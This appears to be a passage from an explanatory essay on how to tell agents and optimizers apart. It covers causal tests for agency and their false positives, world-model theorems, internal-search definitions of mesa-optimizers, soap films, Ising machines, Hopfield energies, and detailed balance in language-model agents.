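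When n is 1, the quickest route is a straight line that crosses at 0.50 metres. When n is 1.5, about the value for glass, the quickest route crosses at about 0.62 metres and so covers less distance in the slow medium. This route takes 9.28 nanoseconds, while the straight line would take 9.32. By Fermat's principle, the light that reaches the receiver takes the new route. Changing n changes the consequences of crossing at each point, and the crossing point moves as if to keep the travel time stationary.

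This appearance comes from keeping the receiver in place. The lamp sends out light in many directions, and the receiver detects only the light that reaches it. Before the change, that light left the lamp at 26.6° from the vertical, and afterwards it left at 31.9°. The lamp was already sending out light at 31.9° before the change, but that light went straight on and passed 25 centimetres beyond the receiver. Similarly, someone who examined only blocked pipes would find bigger rocks in wider pipes, although no rock had grown.

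Now replace the lamp with a laser fixed at 26.6°. Its beam crosses the surface at 0.50 metres whatever the index. With glass below, it bends to 17.3°, reaches the receiver's depth 0.81 metres along and misses by 19 centimetres. The bending follows Snell's law,

sin θ₁ = n sin θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the beam's angles from the vertical above and below the surface. Nothing in this law refers to the receiver, and the beam bends in the same way if someone takes the receiver away.

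A thrown ball also seems to adapt if a physicist fixes its return time at two seconds. On the Moon, it would then peak at 0.8 metres instead of 4.9. But a ball thrown there at the same speed as on Earth would stay up for 12 seconds.

### Variables that produce a false positive

The ray still passes the test if the investigator chooses the wrong variables. Suppose the investigator treats the point where the received light crosses the surface as the candidate decision, and the light's travel time as the candidate utility. The refractive index is then the mechanism that determines how the crossing point affects the travel time. Raising the index moves the crossing point, so the graph has the backward arrow that marks an agent.

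Removing the decision's effects does not expose the mistake. An optician can replace the flat boundary with a lens that focuses the lamp's light on the receiver, which makes the travel time equal for every crossing point. Light then arrives from all over the lens, and delaying every route equally does not change where it crosses. The crossing point stops responding once it no longer affects the travel time, just as the mouse stops responding on the conveyor belt.

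The false positive disappears when the variables are the beam's starting direction and how much it bends at the surface. Moving the receiver changes whether the beam hits it, but doesn't change the rule that determines how the beam bends.

The ball in the valley can also pass the test, without anyone fixing its endpoint, if its resting place counts as the decision and its final height as the utility. Reshaping the valley moves the resting place to the new low point. If the ground were level, raising the whole surface by a metre would not change where the ball stops. The backward arrow disappears only in a more detailed description, where the ball responds at each moment to the slope beneath it and follows the same rule in every valley.

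Kenton and colleagues warn that their algorithm can produce false positives, and their proof that it finds the right agents assumes that only decisions have mechanisms with this kind of backward arrow. The ray and the ball violate that assumption, so they do not refute the theorem. But an investigator studying an unfamiliar system cannot check the assumption independently, because the test is meant to find out which variables are decisions.

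Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position becomes the utility. In some learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using the rewards predicted by a "critic". A detailed graph of such a system contains two agents, while a coarser one contains only one. In a reply to readers, Kenton expected that merging variables would not affect whether a graph contains any agents, but noted that there were no results on this yet. The ray and the ball count against that expectation, since each looks like an agent only in the coarser description.

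A further requirement, that an agent's response depend on information that could be wrong, could exclude them. The mouse adapts because it has information about the ice. If the experimenter secretly replaces very slippery ice with a dry floor, that information will be wrong, and the mouse will at first aim away from the cheese. Light, by contrast, never bends as if glass that has been removed were still there. Kenton and colleagues' conditions already require that an agent be able to become aware of a change. The further requirement would build on this, but applying it would also mean looking for the information inside the system.

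### What an adaptable agent has to know

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to enough changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Such a model describes what would happen if someone intervened, as well as which things tend to occur together. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. The treatment may cure some diseases and produce side effects, so the old associations between symptoms and diseases no longer hold. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor has to know what causes what.

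The proof recovers the model from the points at which an agent's best choice changes. In a version of the mouse example without ice, an experimenter announces that the cheese will go on the left with probability r, and will otherwise be wherever it would have been. The probability that it is on the right is then 0.9(1 − r), so a mouse that always makes the better choice will switch sides when r exceeds 4/9. If the original probability had been 0.6 instead of 0.9, the mouse would have switched at r = 1/6. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore work out the original probability. The observer can reconstruct the whole causal graph by applying mixtures of interventions to every variable that affects the outcome.

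Agents whose choices are slightly worse than the best still reveal an approximate model, though it may lack weak causal links. The theorem requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes, and Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. They also exclude cases where the agent's action alters the parts of the environment that determine its utility, which rules out even the mouse on ice. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction, so the result covers, for example, an industrial robot that moves about and handles tools.

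A companion theorem concerns many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recover the probabilities of events by giving an agent either-or goals. On the icy floor, one could ask a mouse to show by its first move whether it will try to slip at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. A competent mouse picks whichever is more likely, and its answer changes when k reaches 25, which reveals the slip probability. If an agent's success rate on goals with up to n successive steps is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

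√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.25, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.065. The method also worked in a simulated environment with 20 states, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. They also show that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one, where it can succeed without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

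Three papers from 2026 test how far these results extend. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that the conclusion still holds for agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that agents need predictive internal states to perform well on average on suitable prediction tasks. However, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is competent at only some goals, its policy can fit a model that differs from the real environment. An agent that performs well only at a few critical steps may reveal how the environment behaves at those steps and little else.

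A physicist who sees light cross at 0.62 metres can calculate that the index below is 1.5, but the light has no model of glass. It responds to the glass itself, whereas the agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem responds correctly to a description of a change. Even for agents, "contain" is a weaker word than it sounds, because Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Finding out how a network uses such information requires experiments that alter its internal activations.

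### Adaptation without retraining

A frozen network can still adapt if it has a memory or reads descriptions of its situation. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to walk down a corridor to a fork and take the upper or lower arm, as instructed. In one version of the task the "up" and "down" controls were swapped, and most networks had to work out from their own movements which version they were in. A network that simply picked an arm would succeed half the time.

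| Network | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Sees its last three steps | 88% |
| Carries a memory through the whole attempt | 75–78% |
| No memory, but told which version it is in | 100% |

The network without memory did worse than guessing because it often hesitated at the fork. Yamin and colleagues then tried to identify the version from the trained networks' internal activity. When a network first reached the fork, their accuracy was no better than chance. After the network had entered an arm and come back, accuracy was at least 97% for networks with access to their history and still at chance for the one without. The activity of the networks with memory had come to reflect what their controls did, with no further training.

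Whether such a network has changed its policy depends on how the policy is defined. If the policy maps what the network currently sees to its next move, it changes when the network finds that "up" leads down, but if it maps the network's entire history to its next move, it stays the same throughout. Roman Leventov raised a related objection in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' announcement, saying that their method treats decision rules as constant within a single trial, while people can change theirs in response to one event.

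The second reading seems more useful for finding agents, since the network acts differently at the same fork, with the same instruction, when its actions have different effects. But very simple devices also satisfy it. With a few lines of code, an engineer could make a thermostat reverse its output whenever the room keeps getting colder with the heater on. This thermostat would pass the altered-heater test, though only because its designer foresaw that change, just as Yamin and colleagues' training included both versions of the controls. It is therefore more useful to ask how many kinds of change a system can adapt to, how quickly and how well, than to ask whether it adapts at all. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, proposes measures of this sort.

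Kenton and colleagues place language models high on Dennett's scale of adaptation because people can teach these models some things in the prompt. The scale runs from evolution through experience and planning to learning from others. Suppose a prompt states that a "delete" command now only archives files. A model that had avoided the command to protect those files might start using it, although its weights have not changed. If so, the model passes Kenton and colleagues' test without its training process, and the general conclusion about frozen policies does not apply to it.

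The changes a model adapts to are also evidence about its goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a model which adjusts its answers to a user's political views might have the goal of pleasing the user. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that the user enjoys disagreement. If its goal is to please the user, the model should start to argue.

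## Optimization as internal search

An observer can run the adaptation test from outside, but Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal process. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A route planner is a clear example. It searches through possible routes, evaluates each one by adding up travel times, and has a stored objective of making the total small.

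The definition separates what a system's designer or training process optimized it to do from what the system itself optimizes for. An image classifier has low error because a learning algorithm searched through possible settings of its weights, but the finished classifier generally just applies those weights without searching. Evolution likewise selected the heuristics that plants follow. Humans also make their own plans, and some of these, such as plans to have no children, score badly by evolution's standard of reproductive success.

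Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a trained network's mesa-objective, the objective its search actually uses, from its behavioural objective, the one an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Definitions based on prediction can identify only the behavioural objective, which even a brick has.

### Trying options and acting once

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process can produce a candidate, get feedback on it and discard it, so only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one attempt. The missile cannot undo a bad turn, and each turn affects which turns remain possible.

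An investigator can measure the success of a selection process by comparing its output with candidates drawn at random, because the process comes with a list of candidates and a way to score them. A missile has no such list, so the investigator has to decide which hypothetical flights to count as alternatives.

The definition from Hubinger and colleagues covers only selection. It excludes thermostats, plants, and a missile that tracks its target with a simple model but calculates its course from a formula. A chess program involves both selection and control, since it examines many moves that it can discard before playing one that it cannot take back. The quality of its choice depends on its model of the game, so a program with a mistaken rule for castling could search flawlessly and still lose.

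Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. *Searching for Searching for Search* points out that one could even describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". That description seems strained for an ordinary thermostat, because the temperature reading triggers one option directly, without any prediction of what either would lead to.

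### Physical processes that seem to search

Several physical processes also invite a description in terms of candidates and scores.

| Process | What might count as a candidate | What might count as an evaluation | What might represent an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path integral | A path | The angle of the path's arrow | Nothing |
| Soap film between pins | A shape of the film | The pull of surface tension | Nothing separate from the film's energy |
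| Cooling metal | An arrangement of atoms | The forces between atoms | Nothing separate from the metal's energy |
| Coupled oscillators | A pattern of oscillation | The power the pattern loses | The resistors that connect the oscillators |
| Simulated annealing | A proposed change | The calculated change in energy | Numbers stored in memory |

The path integral includes every path between two points, as a search might, but it does not rank them. Each path contributes an arrow of the same length, and the path's action sets only the arrow's direction. Reversing the sign of every path's action would turn the whole chain of arrows into its mirror image and leave the probability unchanged, so the sum does not favor low action over high action. It also eliminates no paths, and it produces a probability rather than a path.

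Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* explains why a quantum computer cannot try every possibility and keep the best, as it should be able to if nature worked that way. A quantum computer can hold all the candidate answers to a problem at once, but a measurement reveals only one of them, at random. To find one marked item among N without using any structure in the problem, a quantum algorithm has to query the list about √N times, which is about 10¹⁵ queries for 2¹⁰⁰ items. Grover's algorithm, which achieves this limit, does resemble a search, because each query flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and a further step turns that difference in sign into a difference in size. A particle in flight goes through no step that singles out a good path.

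*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* reaches a similar conclusion about choice. If a purely quantum system applies two actions in superposition, the result is a sum that does not show which outcome came from which action. No quantum operation can reliably carry out the better of two actions for every possible state, even with unlimited copies of the state it acts on.

### Soap films and short networks

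Soap films, unlike path integrals, settle into a single configuration. If someone joins two glass plates with pins and dips them in soapy water, a film forms between the pins. Its energy is proportional to its area, which is proportional to the length of the network seen through the glass. The shortest network connecting the pins may include extra junctions, called Steiner points, where three branches meet at 120°. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Bringsjord and Taylor argued in *P=NP* (2004) that the film forms this network almost at once, and concluded that a whole class of apparently hard problems must be easy.

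A soap film can settle in a network that is not the shortest. For four pins at the corners of a rectangle 1.2 units wide and 1 unit high, the shortest network has a horizontal bar in the middle and a total length of 2.93. A network with a vertical bar has a length of 3.08, but its branches also meet at 120°, so the tensions balance and the film stays there. To reach the shorter network, the film would have to shrink the vertical bar to nothing, which would first raise the total length to at least 3.12.

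Aaronson tested the claim with glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap, using three to seven pegs. The film usually, but not always, formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, and it did worse with more. Dipping the same arrangement twice could produce entirely different networks. Some contained triangular bubbles, which never occur in a shortest network, and some did not connect all the pegs. *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films* (2008) also describes films that settle into local or absolute minima.

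Search programs also get stuck, so getting stuck does not by itself show that the film is not searching. A better reason to think it is not searching is that it has only one shape at a time, and each junction moves according to the pull of the branches that meet there. Nothing measures the total length or compares it with another. A person could use the film in a search by dipping the plates repeatedly, measuring each network and keeping the shortest. If each dip had a 30% chance of producing the shortest network, ten dips would find it about 97% of the time. The film would produce the candidates, and the person would choose the objective and evaluate them.

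### Machines built to minimize energy

Engineers have built physical systems that solve a user's problem by settling. Most are Ising machines, named after a model of magnetism in which each of many "spins" points up (+1) or down (−1). The energy depends on the products of pairs of spins, each weighted by a number called a coupling, which determines whether the energy is lower when the two spins agree or disagree, and by how much. The user chooses the couplings so that the lowest-energy arrangement encodes the answer.

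Suppose we want to divide weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 kilograms into two equal piles. Let each weight's spin show which pile it is in, and let the energy be

E = (5s₁ + 4s₂ + 3s₃ + 2s₄ + 2s₅)²,

the square of the difference between the piles. Multiplying this out gives a constant and a coupling for each pair of weights. The best split puts 5 and 3 against 4, 2 and 2, with an energy of zero. A split of 5 and 4 against 3, 2 and 2 has an energy of 4, and moving any single weight makes it worse.

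Simulated annealing can escape this local minimum. The program proposes a move and calculates the resulting change in energy, ΔE. It always accepts a reduction, and accepts an increase with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is a "temperature" that it gradually lowers. Moving the 4-kilogram weight raises the energy by 32, and then moving the 3-kilogram weight brings it to zero. The program accepts the first move about 20% of the time at T = 20 and 0.03% at T = 4. This is a search under the definition because the program evaluates proposed moves using a stored objective and rejects some of them.

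A slowly cooled metal escapes from local minima in much the same way, through random thermal jumps, but it has its energy without calculating it. Vadlamani, Xiao and Yablonovitch (2020), in *Physics Successfully Implements Lagrange Multiplier Optimization*, study machines that use physics even more directly. Most are networks of electrical or optical oscillators that lose power in a way that matches the energy of the Ising problem. In one of their models, the strength cᵢ of each oscillation follows

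dcᵢ/dt = (γᵢ − αᵢ)cᵢ − Σⱼ Jᵢⱼcⱼ,

where γᵢ is the gain supplied to the oscillator, αᵢ is its own loss and J contains the couplings. The sign of cᵢ gives the spin. The gains act as Lagrange multipliers, which are quantities that impose constraints on a minimization. In this case, the constraint is that every oscillation must end at +1 or −1.

With two oscillators and a coupling of 1, the spins should end up opposite. If the gain is 0.5 less than the loss, a pattern in which the oscillators agree shrinks at a rate of 1.5, while one in which they disagree grows at a rate of 0.5. Both patterns are present in the initial noise, so with two oscillators the machine seems to compare them and keep the better one. It can't compare every arrangement of spins this way in a larger network, because 100 oscillators have only 100 independent patterns but about 10³⁰ possible arrangements. Once the pattern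 with the least loss starts to grow, the machine moves from there towards lower power loss, and it can get stuck at a local minimum, as the soap film can.

Recent machines differ in how much of the computation they do physically. *Spatially multiplexed opto-electronic Ising machine* (Sevenants, Van Cauwenberge et al., 2026) reports that earlier large machines of this optical type used light only to evaluate the energy, while an external algorithm proposed the changes, typically one spin at a time. In the new machine, the brightness of a patch of light represents each spin. A camera reads all the patches at once, a computer uses the couplings to calculate how each should change, and a screen of adjustable pixels updates them together.

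Sevenants and colleagues tested it on a problem whose solution is a checkerboard, using up to 110,889 spins. It reached the best possible energy for up to 10,000 spins and about 86% of it for the largest problem, where regions of perfect checkerboard formed out of step with their neighbours. On a harder problem with 80 spins, it found the best arrangement in 84% of runs.

According to Sevenants and colleagues, the optics in earlier machines only sped up a calculation, whereas the dynamics of their own machine do the optimizing. The search definition fits the earlier machines better, because they evaluated proposed changes and could reject them.

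Delacour, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Algorithms for Ising Machines from Optimization to Generative AI*, instead distinguish machines by their convergence guarantees. They regard many physics-based machines as "sophisticated heuristics" with no guarantee of reaching the best answer, and favour hardware that runs algorithms with known convergence properties. One such algorithm, parallel tempering, runs copies of the problem at different temperatures and sometimes swaps their states. The machine has to calculate the energy of each copy to decide whether to swap, so this is also explicit search. But search doesn't require a guarantee, since a chess program that looks a few moves ahead is searching even if it misses the best move.

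### Choosing well without searching

The opposite problem is a system that finds a good solution without trying alternatives. The one-step solver that sets a slope to zero and outputs x = 3 never evaluates x = 2, so it is not a search, although it contains a formula for the function it minimizes.

A noughts-and-crosses program that examines every continuation of the game plays identically to a table that lists the program's move for each position. Only the program is an optimizer under the internal-search definition, because the table doesn't search. The difference would matter if the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game. Reversing the program's scoring rule would make it play the new game well, whereas someone would have to recalculate the table's entries.

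Lookup tables become impractical in complex environments because they need an entry for every combination of circumstances. But a system that can handle new circumstances isn't necessarily searching. AlphaGo's policy network picks moves in a single pass, as do the chess networks discussed in AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024). We can't tell from good play alone whether such a network looks ahead or relies on heuristics.

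Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of when training might favour search. Let training supply P bits of optimization for an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a network that does x bits of optimization for itself uses up f(x) of these bits, and training spreads the rest across the situations. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x.

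Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². If there are two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and nearly all the optimization happens in training. With 40 kinds, the best x is 20, and training adds only 15 bits for each situation. Varied environments therefore favour search, at least if a given amount of search does not become harder to learn as N grows.

Search also takes time whenever the network runs. NicholasKees and janus (2022) note in *Searching for Search* that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, produces each piece of output in a fixed number of steps. This rules out long searches within one pass. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage learned search, and speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

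One response is to broaden the definition. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) counts as search any process that takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops notices that their calendar is tight, finds a free hour, and picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than listing complete trips and rejecting most of them. Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment that this definition seems to include solving a standard statistical problem by inverting a matrix. Sourbut would reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals, even if they accept the first one.

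The candidates in a search may also be something other than solutions. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a chess player might search through threats instead of moves, so an investigator who looked only for candidate moves would miss the search. *Searching for Searching for Search* tries to define search in a way that covers every such variation, and concludes that the resulting definition is too broad to help anyone recognize search in a network.

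### Mechanism or interpretation

Hubinger and colleagues say that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically implements. Yet they count learning algorithms as optimizers, and the most common of these, gradient descent, does not choose from a pool of candidates. It keeps one setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error. A ball sinking through honey down the side of a valley similarly moves in the direction that reduces its height. If gradient descent is a search, the ball is excluded by the requirement that an optimizer represent its objective, since gradient descent calculates the slope from a stored formula and the ball does not.

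This requirement is hard to apply to the oscillator machines. An engineer chooses the resistors to encode a problem, but the same resistors carry the currents that solve it. An identical circuit that formed by accident would settle in the same way, although nobody had encoded a problem in it. If only internal structure matters, either both circuits are optimizers or neither is. Counting both would mean counting any set of coupled oscillators, while excluding both would exclude a machine built to solve optimization problems.

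An experimenter can reduce this dependence on interpretation by falsifying a score. If someone overwrites the calculated energy of a bad split with a very low number, a simulated annealing program will tend to keep that split, even though the piles are still unequal. The soap film and the oscillators have no separate score to falsify. The camera in Sevenants and colleagues' machine can give false readings, but only of the current state of the spins, much as a thermostat's sensor misreads the current temperature when wrapped in something cold. By this test, their machine is a controller with a represented objective. The experimenter must first find the score, which is easy in a program that someone wrote but hard in a trained network.

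Under the search definition, an investigator who can find a system's score can use it to predict what the system would choose in conditions that nobody has yet observed. Behavioural definitions do not offer this. In the maze with red doors, for example, the investigator could use the score, without testing a blue door, to determine whether the network was looking for doors or for red things.

The definition is less reliable as a test for danger. Hubinger and colleagues ultimately worry about systems that push the world toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume search is enough to produce such an objective, but concede it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Demski thinks a powerful controller could be severely misaligned without any internal search, although the misalignment would not come from an explicit plan to betray its makers. A torpedo that calculates its course from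 a formula would not count as an optimizer, so an inspection only for search would miss it.

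## Potential functions in neural networks and language-model agents

Finding a stored score inside a trained network is hard, but an investigator can look for something weaker, called a potential function, which assigns each state of a system a number that tends to fall as the system runs. Height is a potential function for the ball in the valley. Some neural networks have a potential function, usually called an energy, because of how their units are connected. Since 2025, physicists have also tried to find one in the behaviour of language models.

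### A network with an energy

Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) describes the classic case, a network whose units are each either on (+1) or off (−1). Units update one at a time. Each unit adds up the states of the others, weighted by the strength of their connections to it, then switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative.

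Take two units that influence each other with strength 1, and let the energy be

E = −s₁s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are their states. The energy is −1 when the units agree and +1 when they differ. If one is on and the other off, whichever updates first switches to match the other. The energy falls from +1 to −1, and the network stays where it is.

With more units, the energy is −½ΣJᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of unit j's influence on unit i. When unit i flips, the energy changes by

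ΔE = 2sᵢhᵢ,

where sᵢ is its state before the flip and hᵢ is its total input. A unit flips only if these have opposite signs, so the energy always falls. Since there are finitely many states, the network must eventually stop, though perhaps at a local minimum. Nothing in the network calculates the energy or compares one state with another, so it settles without searching, as a soap film does.

The proof requires symmetric connections. The energy formula depends only on the average of the two influences between a pair of units, whereas each unit responds only to the influence on itself. Suppose that unit 2 influences unit 1 with strength +1, but unit 1 influences unit 2 with strength −1. Unit 1 then copies unit 2, while unit 2 does the opposite of unit 1. If both start on and unit 2 updates first, the states run through

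(+, +) → (+, −) → (−, −) → (−, +) → (+, +)

and repeat indefinitely. No function of the state can fall at every step of a loop, because the network returns to the value it started from.

Engineers use settling as memory by choosing connections that make particular patterns stable. In *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) stored 18 random patterns in 400 units and flipped 28% of the units in one pattern, which the network then restored. Asymmetric networks can also settle, but are not guaranteed to. In Hopfield's simulations of 30 units with random asymmetric connections, most runs ended in a stable state, while some cycled or wandered within a small region. In *Beyond Fixed Points*, Kumar, Khina and colleagues (2026) use cycles to store very long repeating sequences in asymmetric networks whose units all update together. These networks return to the sequences after heavy random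 disturbance.

Any deterministic network that always settles has a quantity that falls as it runs, namely the number of steps it has left. Hopfield's energy is more informative because one can calculate it from the connections without running the network.

### Detailed balance

If noise is added so that a unit in the symmetric pair matches its partner 88% of the time when it updates, then in the long run each of the two agreeing states occurs 44% of the time and each of the two disagreeing states 6%. The pair is less likely to leave an agreeing state than a disagreeing one, but it is in agreeing states more often. These two effects cancel exactly (0.44 × 0.12 = 0.06 × 0.88), so every transition is as frequent as its reverse. This is called detailed balance, and it is the mark of a system in equilibrium. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) notes that nobody could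 tell whether a film of such a system was running forwards or backwards.

With the same noise, the asymmetric pair spends 25% of its time in each of its four states. These proportions are just as steady, but each step forward around the loop happens 7.3 times as often as the reverse step. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) calls this a nonequilibrium steady state and notes that maintaining one requires continual driving from outside.

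We can test for detailed balance without knowing the potential by multiplying the transition probabilities around a closed loop of states and dividing by the product for the same loop in reverse. This ratio is 1 for the symmetric pair and about 2,900 for the asymmetric one. *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) proves that, for a random process that can get from any state to any other, detailed balance holds exactly when the ratio is 1 for every loop.

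### Energy in attention

Language models use a step called attention, in which each position in a text takes an average of information from other positions, weighted toward better matches. Dehghani explains that this step is identical to one update of a later, continuous kind of Hopfield network if the items being matched are also the items being averaged. In a standard transformer, these items differ and the learned weights change from layer to layer, so the guarantee does not extend to the whole model.

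Some researchers therefore redesign the model. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes the Energy Transformer, which has an energy because it has no separate set of items to average. *NRGPT* (2025) builds a GPT-like model whose layers follow the slope of an energy, and *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) adds momentum and lets the attention weights adjust gradually. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) interprets ordinary attention as a single downhill step on an energy, then designs modified versions that use other descent methods. In all of these, the energy depends on how well pieces of internal information match, which need not relate to progress on a user's task.

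### A potential fitted to agents

In *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) look for a potential in a model's successive answers instead of its layers. In their main task, a state is a word whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1 and Z as 26. The prompt contains one such word and asks for another, which goes into the next prompt. In 20,000 generations each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

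Let T(g ← f) be the probability of going from state f to state g. Song and colleagues choose the potential V that minimizes what they call the action,

S = Σ T(g ← f) e^(−[V(f) − V(g)]/2),

with the sum over all pairs of states and V in units that remove a constant. A step that lowers V by 2 adds 0.37 times its probability to the total, and a step that raises V by 2 adds 2.7 times its probability.

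This action has little in common with the one in mechanics. It sums penalties over all transitions instead of along a path, and minimizing it selects a description of the agent rather than a motion. It is also convex, so any stationary point is a minimum, not a saddle.

If an agent can get from every state to every other, convexity guarantees that a best potential exists, even if the agent has no direction. For the asymmetric pair of units, the best potential is flat, although the pair goes steadily round its loop. If an agent can leave a state but never return, the fit raises that state's potential without limit. This happened with TURKEY, because Claude went from TURKEY to ATTITUDE thousands of times but never reached TURKEY from ATTITUDE.

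### What the data could have refuted

Detailed balance is a stronger claim than the existence of a best potential. It requires

ln[T(g ← f)/T(f ← g)] = V(f) − V(g)

for every pair of states. A single pair can't violate this, because one can always set the difference in V to match. From ATTITUDE, for example, Claude went to PERSONAL in 31 of 3,542 attempts, and from PERSONAL it always went to ATTITUDE. The potential of PERSONAL is therefore 4.7 higher. All of Claude's two-way transitions had ATTITUDE at one end, so they formed no loops and could not have counted against detailed balance.

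Three states with transitions in both directions between each pair give three ratios but only two independent differences in potential. GPT-5 Nano's answers contained 140 such triplets, and the forward and reverse products agreed to within sampling error. This agreement was not guaranteed, since the asymmetric pair would fail a test of this kind badly. The test's precision depends on how often each transition occurred. If all six transitions in a triplet had occurred ten times, the products could differ by a factor of two from sampling noise alone.

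Song and colleagues also studied an agent that fits formulas to data by showing a language model an existing formula and asking for new candidates. The agent made 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. Across pairs of formulas, the two sides of the equation above had a correlation of 0.92.

Because the same transitions are used both to fit the potential and to test it, some correlation could come from the fit itself. An October 2026 version of the paper therefore adds two controls. One redraws the destination of every transition at random, and the other uses the fitted potential to simulate transitions that obey detailed balance by construction.

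| Agent and task | Pairs of states | Measured correlation | Random destinations | Simulated detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, fitting formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 Nano, letters adding up to 100 | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
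| Qwen, letters adding up to a multiple of 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 Nano, random strings | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, random strings | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the model predicts an integer, which a program uses as the seed for the next random string. These agents fail the test, so the method does not find detailed balance everywhere. The formula-fitting agent comes close to satisfying detailed balance. The evidence for a general law is weaker, because two of the other tasks provide only 22 pairs in total and the five-letter words fall well short of the simulation.

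### Why most of the likelier steps go downhill

Song and colleagues then searched for an explicit formula for the fitting agent's potential. The best formula after 4,000 rounds has 49 adjustable parameters and depends on features such as an expression's complexity. Of the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, 69.56% lowered this potential, 25.83% raised it and 4.62% left it unchanged.

These percentages do not measure agreement with detailed balance. An agent in equilibrium that obeys detailed balance goes uphill as often as downhill, since each transition is as frequent as its reverse. A downhill majority can arise because the experiment sampled its starting formulas roughly evenly rather than in proportion to how often the agent would reach them, and because the count leaves out improbable steps. For the noisy symmetric pair of units, a cutoff of 20% would keep every downhill move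 and discard every uphill one. The search also selected the potential's formula because it gave these transitions a small action, and this criterion favours potentials that fall along them.

Song and colleagues point out, by comparison with the flow of molecules, that drift is compatible with detailed balance. A gas that starts in one corner of a box, for example, drifts out of it only until the gas reaches equilibrium.

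### Whether the potential measures distance from a goal

Song and colleagues suggest that the potential reflects, for instance, "how far the LLM perceives it to be from the goal", but their own word task counts against this. The letters of ATTITUDE and PERSONAL both add up to 100, so the two words satisfy the request equally well, yet their potentials differ by 4.7. When the researchers started Gemini from 100 different words and strings, it reached ATTITUDE within ten steps in 99 cases. By Flint's definition, that is an optimizing system with ATTITUDE as its target, even though the request didn't specify that word.

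A simpler reading is that the potential reflects how often the agent ends up in each state. Under detailed balance, a state's potential can be calculated from its long-run frequency, and it equals −ln of that frequency when the transition probabilities include every move. Song and colleagues calculated this quantity separately for GPT-5 Nano's words, and its averages correlated at 0.97 with the fitted potential. They also note that formulas with low potential do not necessarily fit the data better. They interpret this as a difference between the model's "intrinsic cognition" and reality, but one would equally expect it if some formulas are simply more common answers.

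Detailed balance implies little about perception. In a column of air at a uniform 20 °C, molecules cross any given height as often upward as downward, and the potential rises by 1 for every 8.6 kilometres of height, yet no molecule perceives its distance from the ground. An agent that ignored its prompt and drew each word from a fixed list with fixed probabilities would also satisfy detailed balance exactly.

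For the same reason, the finding does not support the paper's suggestion that models learn potentials instead of rules and strategies. Simulated annealing held at one temperature follows an explicit rule, compares proposals using a stored objective, and obeys detailed balance if it proposes each move as often as its reverse. The gas also obeys detailed balance but has no objective, so the condition cannot distinguish a search from physical relaxation.

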